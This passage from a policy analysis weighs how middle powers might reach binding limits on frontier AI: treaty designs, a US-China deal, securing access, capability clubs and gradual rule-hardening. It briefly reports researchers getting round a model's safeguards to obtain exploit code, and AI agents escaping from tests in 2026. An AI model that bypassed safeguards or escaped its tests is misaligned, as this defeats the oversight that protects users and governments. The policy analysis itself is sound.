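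Under the stricter treaty, members would themselves limit foreign AI services, so a threat to withdraw those services would matter much less. But their businesses and armies would still go without the best tools while their rivals used them.

Retaliation by the United States is a harder problem. Washington can approach members one at a time and offer each better terms for leaving. It can also hurt suppliers directly because some, such as ASML, need American parts. Leicht calls the treaty an all-in strategy with no off-ramps and "great rewards for defection". The treaty's proponents reply that acting together spreads the losses, but they concede that the first version of the proposal does not deal with pressure on individual members. They suggest very heavy penalties for defection, which might hold a coalition together once it exists but would also make governments more reluctant to join.

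Middle powers could instead promise to help each other. Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers* describes collective economic security agreements, in which willing states would coordinate their responses to unilateral tariffs, somewhat as NATO members promise to defend each other. A joint response worked recently, when President Trump threatened to invade Greenland and to put crippling tariffs on any country that stood in his way. European leaders supported Denmark and said they were ready to take trade counter-measures, financial markets reacted sharply, and Trump settled for an enhanced security pact, according to Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*.

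Greenland shows that Washington sometimes backs down, but it was an unusually easy case for unity. European governments were defending an ally's territory, and market pressure helped make Washington back down. Under a treaty on ASI, they would have to accept losses now to prevent a disaster that many of their voters have never thought about. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) adds that the administration imposed the June shutdown for domestic cybersecurity reasons without seriously considering its allies, and he concludes that no economic interdependence truly binds such a government. If he is right, even an embargo by a united coalition might not change the administration's mind.

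Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* also recommends that middle powers act collectively, but through a modest effort that preserves their choices and bargaining power and avoids confrontation with either superpower. The market-access proposal might fit this advice, but the treaty could not, because it is supposed to work through confrontation.

The most difficult objection may be that the members' interests differ. In January 2026, Carney urged middle powers to act together, but nine months later the response was patchy, according to Hindustan Times. Many countries in the global south have long regarded the United States as a bully, but they resent other Western countries too. Brazil, India and South Africa see no reason Canada should lead them. The Lowy Institute's *Middle powers talk big* describes Carney's listeners as "willing ears but unwilling governments".

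The treaty's costs would also fall very unevenly. South Korea and the Netherlands would lose sales to some of their best customers, while a country with no chip industry and little use of frontier AI would give up almost nothing, at least until the sanctions widened. The states whose participation matters most therefore have the strongest reasons to refuse, and they could instead use their leverage to secure access to American models for themselves. A workable treaty would probably have to compensate them. Brazil or Germany, for example, might have to pay South Korea for lost memory chip sales.

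LaForge and Orr admit that agreement will be difficult but point to cooperation on nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate. Supporters of the treaty expect shared fear to hold the coalition together. They think a coalition with superficial motives would be easy to break, but leaders who expected their countries to lose their independence even in the best outcome of the race would be hard to buy off. That seems psychologically right, but it requires several governments, at about the same time, to believe in ASI strongly enough to risk their alliances over it.

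### Who would join first

The treaty's logic suggests that the first signatories would be countries whose leaders take ASI seriously and whose economies have little to lose from restrictions on AI trade. They would lose little from signing until the restrictions took effect. Membership would probably grow slowly before the treaty reached its activation threshold, especially just before, because the next signature would trigger the restrictions for everyone. It should grow faster afterwards, as countries outside the treaty lost more from being excluded. The chip suppliers would join late unless someone compensated them. If either superpower joined, the other would soon follow.

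The EU is the natural first member of the market-access version. It has the largest market among the possible members and already has rules for general-purpose models, so joining would mostly mean enforcing its own law and recognising other members' tests. The UK and Canada could follow with laws on testing or incident reports. India's market would make it a valuable member here too, but it would have less reason to join early if it could wait to see whether the companies complied.

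The Call for Control gives an early but imperfect indication of which middle powers might join a treaty. PYMNTS's summary names India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa as countries outside the EU that could use their influence. Only South Africa was on the Call's first list. Some of the others may have joined since, but countries that hesitated over a statement without legal force are unlikely to be the first to close their markets. A better test will be whether, before the Geneva summit, any government passes a law that lets it refuse a frontier model whose developer has not allowed an independent audit.

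## The case for an agreement between the United States and China first

A government can keep an unaudited model out of its market, but the developer abroad can keep training more dangerous ones. Some researchers therefore think that the United States and China must agree on limits first, and that middle powers matter mainly as later members. The most detailed plan of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published in November 2025.

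Scher and colleagues think a halt must eventually cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The plan therefore still needs middle powers, and on these rough estimates from 2025, Washington and Beijing would have perhaps two years to bring everyone else in.

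### A council of two

As the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, the United States and China would appoint the head of a technical body, set and fund its budget, and approve inspections of suspected sites. Any new policy would need the consent of both, and either could veto the technical body's decisions.

Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers because the rules may need to change quickly. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, two years from now a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 9 × 10^24 today, so a fixed limit would soon become too loose. The draft restricts research on algorithms to slow this trend, but some progress would probably continue. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately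 for 30 days, after which the Council would have to approve the change.

They also think the two governments would dominate any AI agreement, regardless of its terms. Until the Council admitted other states, it could invite selected members to its discussions. The draft compares the Council to the board of governors that oversees nuclear inspections. This overstates the similarity, because that board has 35 members.

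The Council could also amend the agreement without the consent of the other parties, which could only make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years. Normally an amendment doesn't bind a party that hasn't accepted it, but the Vienna Convention lets a treaty provide otherwise. The Canadian or South Korean parliament would therefore have to approve a text that two foreign governments could later rewrite.

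### What other members would have to do

The table lists the main duties in the MIRI draft. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Subject | Duty of each party | Who checks or decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Ban runs above 10^24 operations and report runs above 10^22 before they start | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who must both approve in writing |
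| Existing chips | Within 120 days, register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a declared facility | The technical body, with continuous monitoring on site |
| New chips | Open factories to monitors, starting with those that make high-bandwidth memory | The technical body; the Council may also cap yearly production |
| Research | Ban or monitor work on better training methods and better AI chips | The technical body, with American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations |
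| Suspected sites | Admit inspectors within 24 hours | The Council, by consensus |

The draft's ban on large training runs starts at a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times as much computing as the ban would allow. The limit would therefore affect middle powers with no developer near the frontier. Many of them adapt openly released foreign models to local needs, and the draft would restrict this too by limiting further training of models that predate the agreement to 10^23 operations.

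The lower threshold would cover even more projects. A cluster of 16 H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, so a university lab in Singapore might need American and Chinese inspectors to approve its experiment. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars if neither Council member objected.

Taiwan needs a separate arrangement because China would not accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already admits international nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They propose a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

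### What joining would bring

Members could keep their AI chips, allow private ownership of them, and continue running existing models. They could normally buy chips from one another, and would pay nothing towards the regular budget unless they joined the Council. But they would gain no right to use other members' models, so a country that mainly wants access to the best American AI would get little from joining.

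Staying out could seriously harm a country. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to an outsider. They would also need authorisation to sell it other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including many of those in phones and cars. The draft treats any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build ASI. If France stayed out and a French company trained a model with 10^25 operations, other countries could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or a military strike on the data centre.

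Article VI.4, which controls sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, would probably decide whether South Korea joined the agreement. If it joined, its memory makers would have to admit monitors, and a cap on AI chip production would reduce demand for their memory. If it stayed out, they could lose access to the foreign machines they need to make advanced memory. South Korea would therefore probably join, but it should bargain hard beforehand because of Article XV.

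Article XV requires a withdrawing state to give up or disable its larger AI chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, under outside supervision, during a 12-month notice period. If the Council imposed a production cap that a later Korean government found intolerable, that government could escape the cap only by giving up the industry it wanted to protect.

### Two other draft agreements

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that also relies on access to chips. An international agency would set safety standards for frontier training and check whether each country enforced them. Members would stop exporting large quantities of the best AI chips to countries the agency had not certified. Stockpiling would not help an uncertified country for long, because its companies would need each new generation of chips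 to stay competitive.

Frontier training could continue under Belfield's plan, so members would give up much less than under the MIRI draft. Countries would also join in a different order. Belfield considers an agency of American allies more likely than one that includes China, mainly because of US-Chinese rivalry, China's objections to chip export controls, and fears of espionage. The agreement needs active support from only five suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If he is right, some middle powers could help found a strong regime without waiting for a deal with China.

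The rule on chip imports would determine whether South Korea joins. The country would need certification to keep importing the best chips and, as a supplier, would have to help withhold them from others. It already cooperates with American export controls, so the second requirement would be a smaller change than it sounds. The plan might also help its exporters, since China could regain access to advanced chips by meeting the standards. Belfield expects more resentment from large importers without rules for frontier AI, such as the United Arab Emirates.

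The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) gives neither the United States nor China a special role. Any state could join, and the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute limits. They would also promise to negotiate the creation of an international verification agency.

For South Korea, the decisive clause would be Article II.1, which bans developing, possessing or using any AI system above 10^24 operations. Korean companies and ministries would have to stop using nearly all of the leading models, including foreign ones, whereas the MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models. Because the treaty's substantive articles also deny nothing to countries that stay out, South Korea would have little reason to join before its competitors did. Miotti wrote this treaty at Conjecture, one of the organisations behind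 the later treaty for middle powers. The later treaty adds export controls and sanctions, which this one lacks.

### Where the talks stood in November 2026

American and Chinese leaders have so far agreed to talk about AI risks, but not to limit training. At the 2025 summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum, President Xi Jinping promoted a world AI organisation that could set rules. The United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

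In September 2026, Xi and President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House promised another exchange by November in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet gave no start date for the incident channel, and the two sides had not made clear which incidents it would cover or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The channel is not yet even a semi-binding commitment, because it gives neither country a specific duty.

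After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he put the American lead over China at a year or more and said he did not want to open up American AI to China. His estimate of the lead is at least double the MIRI team's estimate of six months. A president who thinks his country is that far ahead will think it has a lot to lose from a mutual halt.

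The leaders met again for about an hour on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that left large disputes over AI chips and export controls unsettled. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China had objected.

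The most concrete result concerned military AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This would go further than the two countries' 2024 understanding about AI and nuclear weapons, but this account comes from one American official. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

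The MIRI draft includes a hypothetical path to a full agreement, and the talks have covered only a little of it. The path starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders, followed by secure communication between officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The two sides would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after those steps. By Shenzhen they had made some general statements and promised a channel. Starting to give advance notice of training runs would be a much better sign of progress than another friendly summit.

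### Rules written by two powers

The main objection is that two rivals would write rules for everyone else and leave other countries unable to check whether the two complied. Belfield expects a related complaint about his plan, that it would unfairly separate states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability from those that are not. The complaint applies even more strongly to the MIRI draft, because its Council can change the rules after other countries have joined.

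The inspection rules also favour the United States and China. Each would run its own verification programme, and the technical body would have to give both countries all its information. Canada or Japan would have no such right. Any party could demand an explanation of suspicious activity within five days and ask for an inspection, but the Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory.

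The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it. Copying this rule would remove much of the unfairness, though either superpower might then refuse to sign.

Other countries would have some means of verifying compliance. They could use their own satellites and spies, and whistleblowers could report violations to them. They would also benefit from the rivalry between the United States and China, since each would have a strong reason to catch the other cheating. That rivalry would not protect them if the two governments agreed to relax the rules or exempt their own projects.

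Supporters can reply that no other order of joining removes the main risk. Even if every middle power signed a fair treaty, most frontier training would continue in the United States and China, outside the treaty. Canada would be safer under an agreement that stopped both countries, even if its terms were unfair.

I find this reply only half convincing.

The argument for starting with the United States and China shows that both have to join eventually, but not that they have to join before everyone else. The MIRI draft would halt AI chip production at any factory that monitors could not track, and it gives countries only 120 days to register their clusters. The United States and China would therefore need the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to cooperate almost from the first day. Those suppliers could ask for seats on the Council or better inspection rights in return, and would have the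 most bargaining power just before the agreement took effect.

### What this view predicts

If this view is right, few middle powers will accept binding limits on frontier AI before a US-China deal, because the limits would restrict them without making them much safer. Many should join soon after a deal. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join eventually, attracted by security and access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, pushed by sanctions. They give no timetable, but their estimate of when the next developer would catch up implies that the main countries would have to join within about two years.

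A forecast for any one country would then depend mostly on the chance of a deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a US-China deal by 2030 has a 10% chance, and that South Korea has an 80% chance of accepting binding limits by then if there is a deal and a 2% chance if there is not. Its overall chance of accepting them would be about 10%. Doubling the chance of a deal would raise this to about 18%, while doubling South Korea's chance of accepting limits without a deal would raise it to only about 12%.

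As of November 2026, middle powers had accepted no binding limits on frontier training. This fits the first half of the prediction but supports it only weakly, because we would expect the same if governments were simply slow. If several middle powers ratified a treaty with such limits while the United States and China were still only talking, that would be strong evidence against this view.

The second half is untested, and testing it would require more than an incident channel: the United States and China would first have to accept verified limits on their own training. Chip suppliers and countries with large data centres would probably then join early, because the trade restrictions would hurt them most. Scher and colleagues expect permanent members of the UN Security Council and other strong states to join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. France and the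 UK are permanent members, so they might hold out longer than South Korea.

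## The case for securing AI access and capability before accepting limits

A middle power would still depend on foreign companies for the best AI whether it joined a treaty with its peers or one led by Washington and Beijing. Some analysts think that, before accepting any limits, it should make sure it can get these companies' models, use them well and defend itself against people who misuse them. They don't deny that advanced AI is dangerous, but they think a middle power has little influence over how American and Chinese companies build it.

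### Leicht's case against starting with limits

Leicht made the argument in a January 2026 essay addressed to AI safety advocates. He thinks they have tried to change AI development in the United States and China from outside, through domestic laws and international agreements, and that neither the laws nor the agreements can bind the US government.

The EU is Leicht's main example of the domestic route. He considers the rules on general-purpose models the strongest part of the AI Act, and the safety chapter of the code of practice an effective way to apply them. He still doubts that the EU would enforce a rule that seriously burdened an American developer. The Act also makes developers more transparent, but he is unsure how much it adds to California's Senate Bill 53. On international agreements, he thinks the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects, and he sees no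 way that a US government would let other countries decide how it develops AI. He expects little change under a Democratic president.

His argument about timing is more original. Rules that work through a large consumer market spread best when few politicians are paying attention. Officials settle the details, companies build compliance departments, and by the time anyone objects, the rules are hard to remove. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, succeeded in roughly this way. AI rules can no longer spread this way because governments now treat AI as a strategic matter, and the US government watches how foreign regulators treat American companies.

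Treaty supporters are relying on the opposite, that growing alarm will bring governments in. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. After a summer of AI incidents, 20 countries backed the Call for Control at its launch, so attention can produce support. But the Call contains no specific duties, and Leicht's argument is about rules that require governments to give something up.

He would have safety advocates work on deployment instead, for three main reasons:

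- Criminals and terrorists may use AI against rich middle powers early, before their governments have prepared. A government that cannot regulate the models has to pay for defences.
- If AI replaces workers, the United States can tax the companies that profit and redistribute the money. A country whose wages turn into payments to American companies has much less to tax.
- AI that spreads unevenly could start wars, because a state may attack while it has a temporary advantage or before a rival gains one.

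This reasoning is strongest against limits on training, which depend on what happens in California or Hangzhou. It is much weaker against duties a government can carry out at home, such as reporting incidents or paying for a testing body. Leicht would worry that these duties use up scarce talent and goodwill.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Access can be fragile too. Leicht's *Cut Off* predicted in May 2026 that the best models would soon be scarce outside the United States. Developers were holding back models with dangerous cyber capabilities, and they feared that rivals would copy a model by training on its outputs. Each new foreign customer also uses computing power that could have gone to an American one. Leicht expected the US government, once it had a role in approving releases, to use access as leverage in unrelated disputes. Falling prices would not solve the problem, because last year's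 capabilities get cheaper while the newest ones get more expensive.

The US government cut off foreign access a month later. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defence against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

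On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

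The two sides disagreed about whether the order was justified. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company had an interest in this result, but by its own account the US government's testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

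American users got Mythos back first. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Commerce Department cleared it on 26 June for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic added a filter against the reported technique and promised US agencies early access to its most capable new models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. None of these commitments gives foreign governments advance notice of another suspension or any say in it.

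OpenAI faced similar pressure. After a request from the US government, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Foreign leaders mostly responded to the order by calling for more independence. "It is never a good idea to have one option," Carney said (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). The European Commission called the order another example of why the EU needed technological autonomy (Jones, *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive*, 2026). Bergen and Nussbaum, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, report that French prime minister Sébastien Lecornu announced a civil service tool based on Mistral's technology. The G7 leaders were meeting in France that week, and their draft statement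 promised only to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks. None of the reactions Bergen and Nussbaum describe was a call for binding limits.

The order probably strengthened existing plans more than it created new ones. The EU had launched its technology sovereignty initiative earlier that month, and Carney had been promoting a coalition of middle powers since January. Canada still signed the Call for Control three months later. A government can evidently seek its own AI while endorsing oversight in principle, at least when the endorsement doesn't require it to give anything up.

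An analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputes that Washington was using a "kill switch" against Europe. It suggests that officials wanted to fix a safety problem and that export control was the only legal tool they had. This is plausible, since the models were unavailable in the United States too. If the lack of a suitable law caused the cut-off, a better American law could prevent another one without any action by middle powers. But the government restored Mythos to American organisations first, and losing software harms a foreign hospital or bank even if nobody intended it.

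### Four scenarios and what they imply for signing

How much a cut-off would hurt a country depends on what else it could use. Winter-Levy and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research organisation, therefore build their scenarios from two variables: the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", meaning the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

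The scenario called Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. In this scenario, one or a few companies build systems that others cannot easily copy, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and security agencies push to restrict the best models. The best option for some middle powers may then be to hold a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

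The other three scenarios are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. Their positions in the table are inferred from their names, and the strategies in those three rows are also inferences. The entire last column is inferred because Winter-Levy and colleagues write about strategy, not treaties.

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Strategy | Likely willingness to sign (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
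| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Hold a position in the supply chain that secures access | Low among chip suppliers, higher among states with no access to lose |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Qualify for a better tier, for example with secure data centres | High for security duties that Washington asks for, low for limits it opposes |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Change the economy and public services quickly | Fairly high for incident reporting, low for anything that slows use at home |
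| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Adopt AI faster and better than competitors | Moderate for testing rules, with little urgency |

In Chokepoint World, suppliers such as South Korea and the Netherlands would probably use their position to keep their own access rather than to restrain American companies. A country with neither chips nor access would risk less by signing a binding commitment. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* makes the related point that states with weak positions in an AI economy may have an incentive to slow AI down. These states might sign early, but their signatures would put little pressure on anyone.

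Tiered Access could produce a different kind of binding commitment. If the United States ranked countries by how well they protected its models, governments would accept inspections and strict rules on data centres to move up the ranking. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the United States and the nine partners that signed the Pax Silica declaration in November 2026 already say they will work together against the theft of AI technology. Commitments like these would protect models from theft without limiting what American companies build.

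A small gap would make market conditions easier to enforce. If a developer refused to let a Canadian agency test its model, Canada could buy one nearly as good from another developer. Adopt for Advantage is therefore the best world for the market-access proposal, but slow progress would make it less urgent. In Transform or Die, so many developers could build dangerous models that a training limit would be hard to verify, and governments might care more about learning quickly when something had gone wrong.

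Governments do not yet know which scenario they are in, and it may differ by task. Anthropic's tests suggest almost no gap on the exploit that led to the June order, but the company also claims Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise governments to keep their options open where the right choice is unclear. A government that followed this advice would prefer a short agreement with regular reviews and an easy exit, and would probably refuse one that made it give up its chips if it left.

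### Two proposals to pool capability

In February 2026, ECFR proposed a "capability club" that would put guaranteed access to frontier AI first. It argued that depending on the United States or China for access invites coercion, and that no middle power can afford to catch up alone. The EU and countries such as Japan, Canada and India would therefore share the costs, pool their data and computing power, and jointly research cheaper routes to the frontier. For example, the EU would let other members use its planned "gigafactories", each with up to 100,000 advanced chips, in return for money and access to their computers.

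Cooperation on rules might come later. ECFR argues that most middle powers are uninterested in joint regulation, citing Japan's innovation-focused AI law and India's light-touch approach, so a club that started with rules would attract few members.

Brookings's September proposal for "modular sovereignty" is more modest. Members would share what requires scale, including major training runs, computing power and testing, but each would control its own applications. They would concentrate on industrial and physical AI for places such as hospitals, power grids and ports, where buyers care about who controls a system as well as what it costs. Governments would make binding, reciprocal promises to buy from one another's companies. Middle powers that reject binding safety rules may still accept binding purchasing rules because these bring their companies customers.

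Money is a serious problem for both plans. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national funding programs can plausibly provide only tens of billions. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion expected from investors. The total is about 5% of what five American companies were expected to spend in 2026 alone. Dependence on American chips is another weakness. Japan's Noetra, a consortium that builds AI models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would remain exposed to American export rules.

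Washington may also object. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter telling partners that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with its own. Reuters, which reported on the draft, could not determine whether the department would send it. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that Washington might respond to an independent group by making separate deals with its members.

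### Whether a club would make safety commitments easier

A club could make some commitments easier to reach. If members ran a testing laboratory together, they would know how its staff worked and could accept its results without repeating every test. They could also write safety requirements into their joint purchasing contracts. Companies that wanted the business would have to meet those requirements, even without any agreement from Washington.

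Above all, a club could enforce its rules by withholding access from members that broke them, as long as it offered something better than the open market. Suppose a rule on testing costs a member $200 million a year, and the club's computers and models are worth $500 million a year more to it than anything it could get elsewhere. The member would accept the rule to keep its access, so even a text without treaty force would be semi-binding. But if cheap Chinese models improved until the club's advantage was worth only $100 million a year, the member would rather leave than comply.

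Limits on training would become harder to agree on once members had paid for gigafactories. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100 chips could pass California's frontier threshold in about 11 days at full speed, or in a month at 40% of that speed. It would reach the limit in the MIRI draft within a day. A ban on training above that limit would leave the chips partly idle, and the companies and researchers who used them would oppose it.

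Leicht notes that safety advocates have hesitated to support more European computing power because it might add another competitor to the AI race. He thinks this is a bad reason to oppose it. A club with so little money would probably not become a serious competitor soon, so the fear seems overstated for now. But a government could start defending an expensive programme politically much earlier, since it does not need the world's best model to do so.

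Members' willingness to accept a limit therefore depends a lot on what the club is for. Brookings' version would leave the frontier to others, so members would have less reason to resist a limit there, though their large shared training runs might still exceed a low limit. In ECFR's version, members would pursue breakthroughs at the frontier. Before building anything, the founders could agree to submit every large training run to outside tests and to stop these runs if other developers accepted a verified limit. This promise would be easier to get at that stage, because members would not yet have staff and investors to protect.

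### What access would leave unsolved

Treaty advocates reply that access won through dependence can be withdrawn, and the June cut-off is their best example. Chatham House argues more generally that countries that align with a superpower have little room for manoeuvre if its priorities shift. It adds that alignment can still be the most rational choice for a country with acute security threats or limited technical capacity.

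Leicht's remedy is to trade computing power for access. A country would offer American companies cheap energy and quick permits for data centres, and in return the companies would guarantee access to their best models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggests offering about a gigawatt of capacity, built within one to two years, and asking for parity of access. If a company broke the contract, the host could cut the power and idle its data centre. If the US government forced the company to break it, Washington would face an angry lobby at home.

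This arrangement might well have shortened the June suspension, but would not have prevented it. Anthropic received the order on a Friday evening and complied at once, and a contract with a foreign government would not have let it refuse. A host that cut the power in response would have punished a company that was already working to restore access. The arrangement protects better against a slow commercial decision to favour American customers than against a sudden security order.

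Access to AI models does not let a country prevent accidents abroad, but it can help the country defend itself against smaller ones. When AI agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, a country with full access to the same models could not have stopped the tests, but it could have used the models to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems. If a company lost control of an AI far more capable than people, better defences and a good contract would probably be useless, and Leicht's programme of work on deployment has no real answer to this case.

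A treaty without the United States or China would not prevent such an accident either, unless its penalties pushed them to join. Leicht allows that middle powers could influence AI development again after they had built up their economies and strategic position. Treaty advocates consider this too slow. Large data centres take about two years to build, and a club would take longer. If progress is fast, the dangerous research could be finished before members had any of the strength Leicht wants them to acquire first.

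## The case for gradual hardening of voluntary rules, or for action after a crisis

Some analysts expect binding rules on AI to develop gradually from shared practice, without a bold treaty, a superpower deal or an expensive club. Government institutes would test models together, and standards bodies would write down the methods that worked. Regulators and large buyers would then require those methods. Any eventual treaty would mainly record what most states already did. Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner, Hodes, who calls this "convergence through practice".

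In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress may become politically possible only after an AI crisis. This could be true even if voluntary rules also harden gradually, since a crisis might turn existing practice into law. But the two views differ on what to expect in quiet periods. If the gradualists are right, voluntary rules should keep turning into duties even when nothing goes badly wrong.

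### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

The best evidence on the gradualist claim is Schwab and colleagues' mapping of rules on general-purpose AI. It covers the EU, the twelve countries in the earlier table of signatories, and Chile, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Switzerland and Taiwan. The team chose these for regional spread and partly for the languages it could read, so the results do not describe middle powers in general.

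The team looked for provisions in four areas:

- **Systemic risk assessment:** duties to judge whether a model could seriously harm a whole sector or society.
- **Evaluation and verification:** tests of what a model does, and checks on claims about it.
- **Prohibitions and monitoring:** bans on certain uses, capabilities or outcomes, and ways of noticing a breach.
- **Serious incident reporting:** duties to tell someone after serious harm has occurred.

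For each jurisdiction, a researcher searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites with a fixed set of terms, and an outside expert checked the result. If a completed search found nothing in an area, the team recorded a "confirmed absence", though the search could have missed a rule. If the search was incomplete, they marked the area as uncertain. Most trackers list only existing rules, so readers can't tell whether a country has no rule or nobody checked.

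By 30 July 2026 the team had recorded 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) were in binding law. The EU and Brazil accounted for more than half of those 85. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own, although EU law binds two of them, France and Germany.

According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the body of the paper counts one such duty, in an article of South Korea's AI law. Of the 136 evaluation provisions, 90 mention self-assessment by organisations, while 30 allow assessment by an independent third party.

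These figures show how far hardening has to go, but they cover only one point in time, so they cannot show whether it is happening. The paper's individual cases are more informative. Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies disclose their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. A Japanese expert told the team that companies treat ministry guidance as an instruction. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI could lose its licence.

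Other cases count against gradual hardening. Brazil's AI bill has been before the legislature for more than three years, and Chile's new government has not supported the bill it inherited. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. The EU has removed the European Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity, which was one way a voluntary code could have hardened.

Voluntary rules seem to harden where the authority already has leverage over the company, as a bank supervisor or a government buyer does. Few middle powers have such leverage over a developer in California. The case for gradual hardening therefore seems fairly strong for organisations that use AI but weak for those that build frontier models. Schwab and colleagues suggest repeating the mapping after a year, which would test the claim much better.

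### The legal work a treaty would require

A government that joins a treaty has to make its domestic law match. The mapping gives a rough idea of how much new law the government would have to write.

| Treaty duty for developers | Where binding law already has it | What others would need |
|---|---|---|
| Assess a model's systemic risks | EU, South Korea | A new duty in law |
| Test the model | EU, arguably South Korea | A new duty in law, though eleven of the twenty already have an evaluation body |
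| Report serious incidents | EU | A duty with a deadline and a penalty; ten have no reporting duty of their own |
| Keep the model below a dangerous capability | Nowhere | An agreed threshold, a test for it and a law |

The hypothetical treaty article would give governments 72 hours to report a serious incident. Canada has an institute that could receive and analyse reports, but nobody is required to send them. Its parliament would have to decide who must report what, to whom, and the penalty for not reporting. India requires some cyber incidents, including AI-assisted attacks, to be reported within six hours, so it could meet the article for those, but its rule would not cover a model failure that involved no attack. Brazil has a 72-hour rule with consequences, but only for generative AI in its courts.

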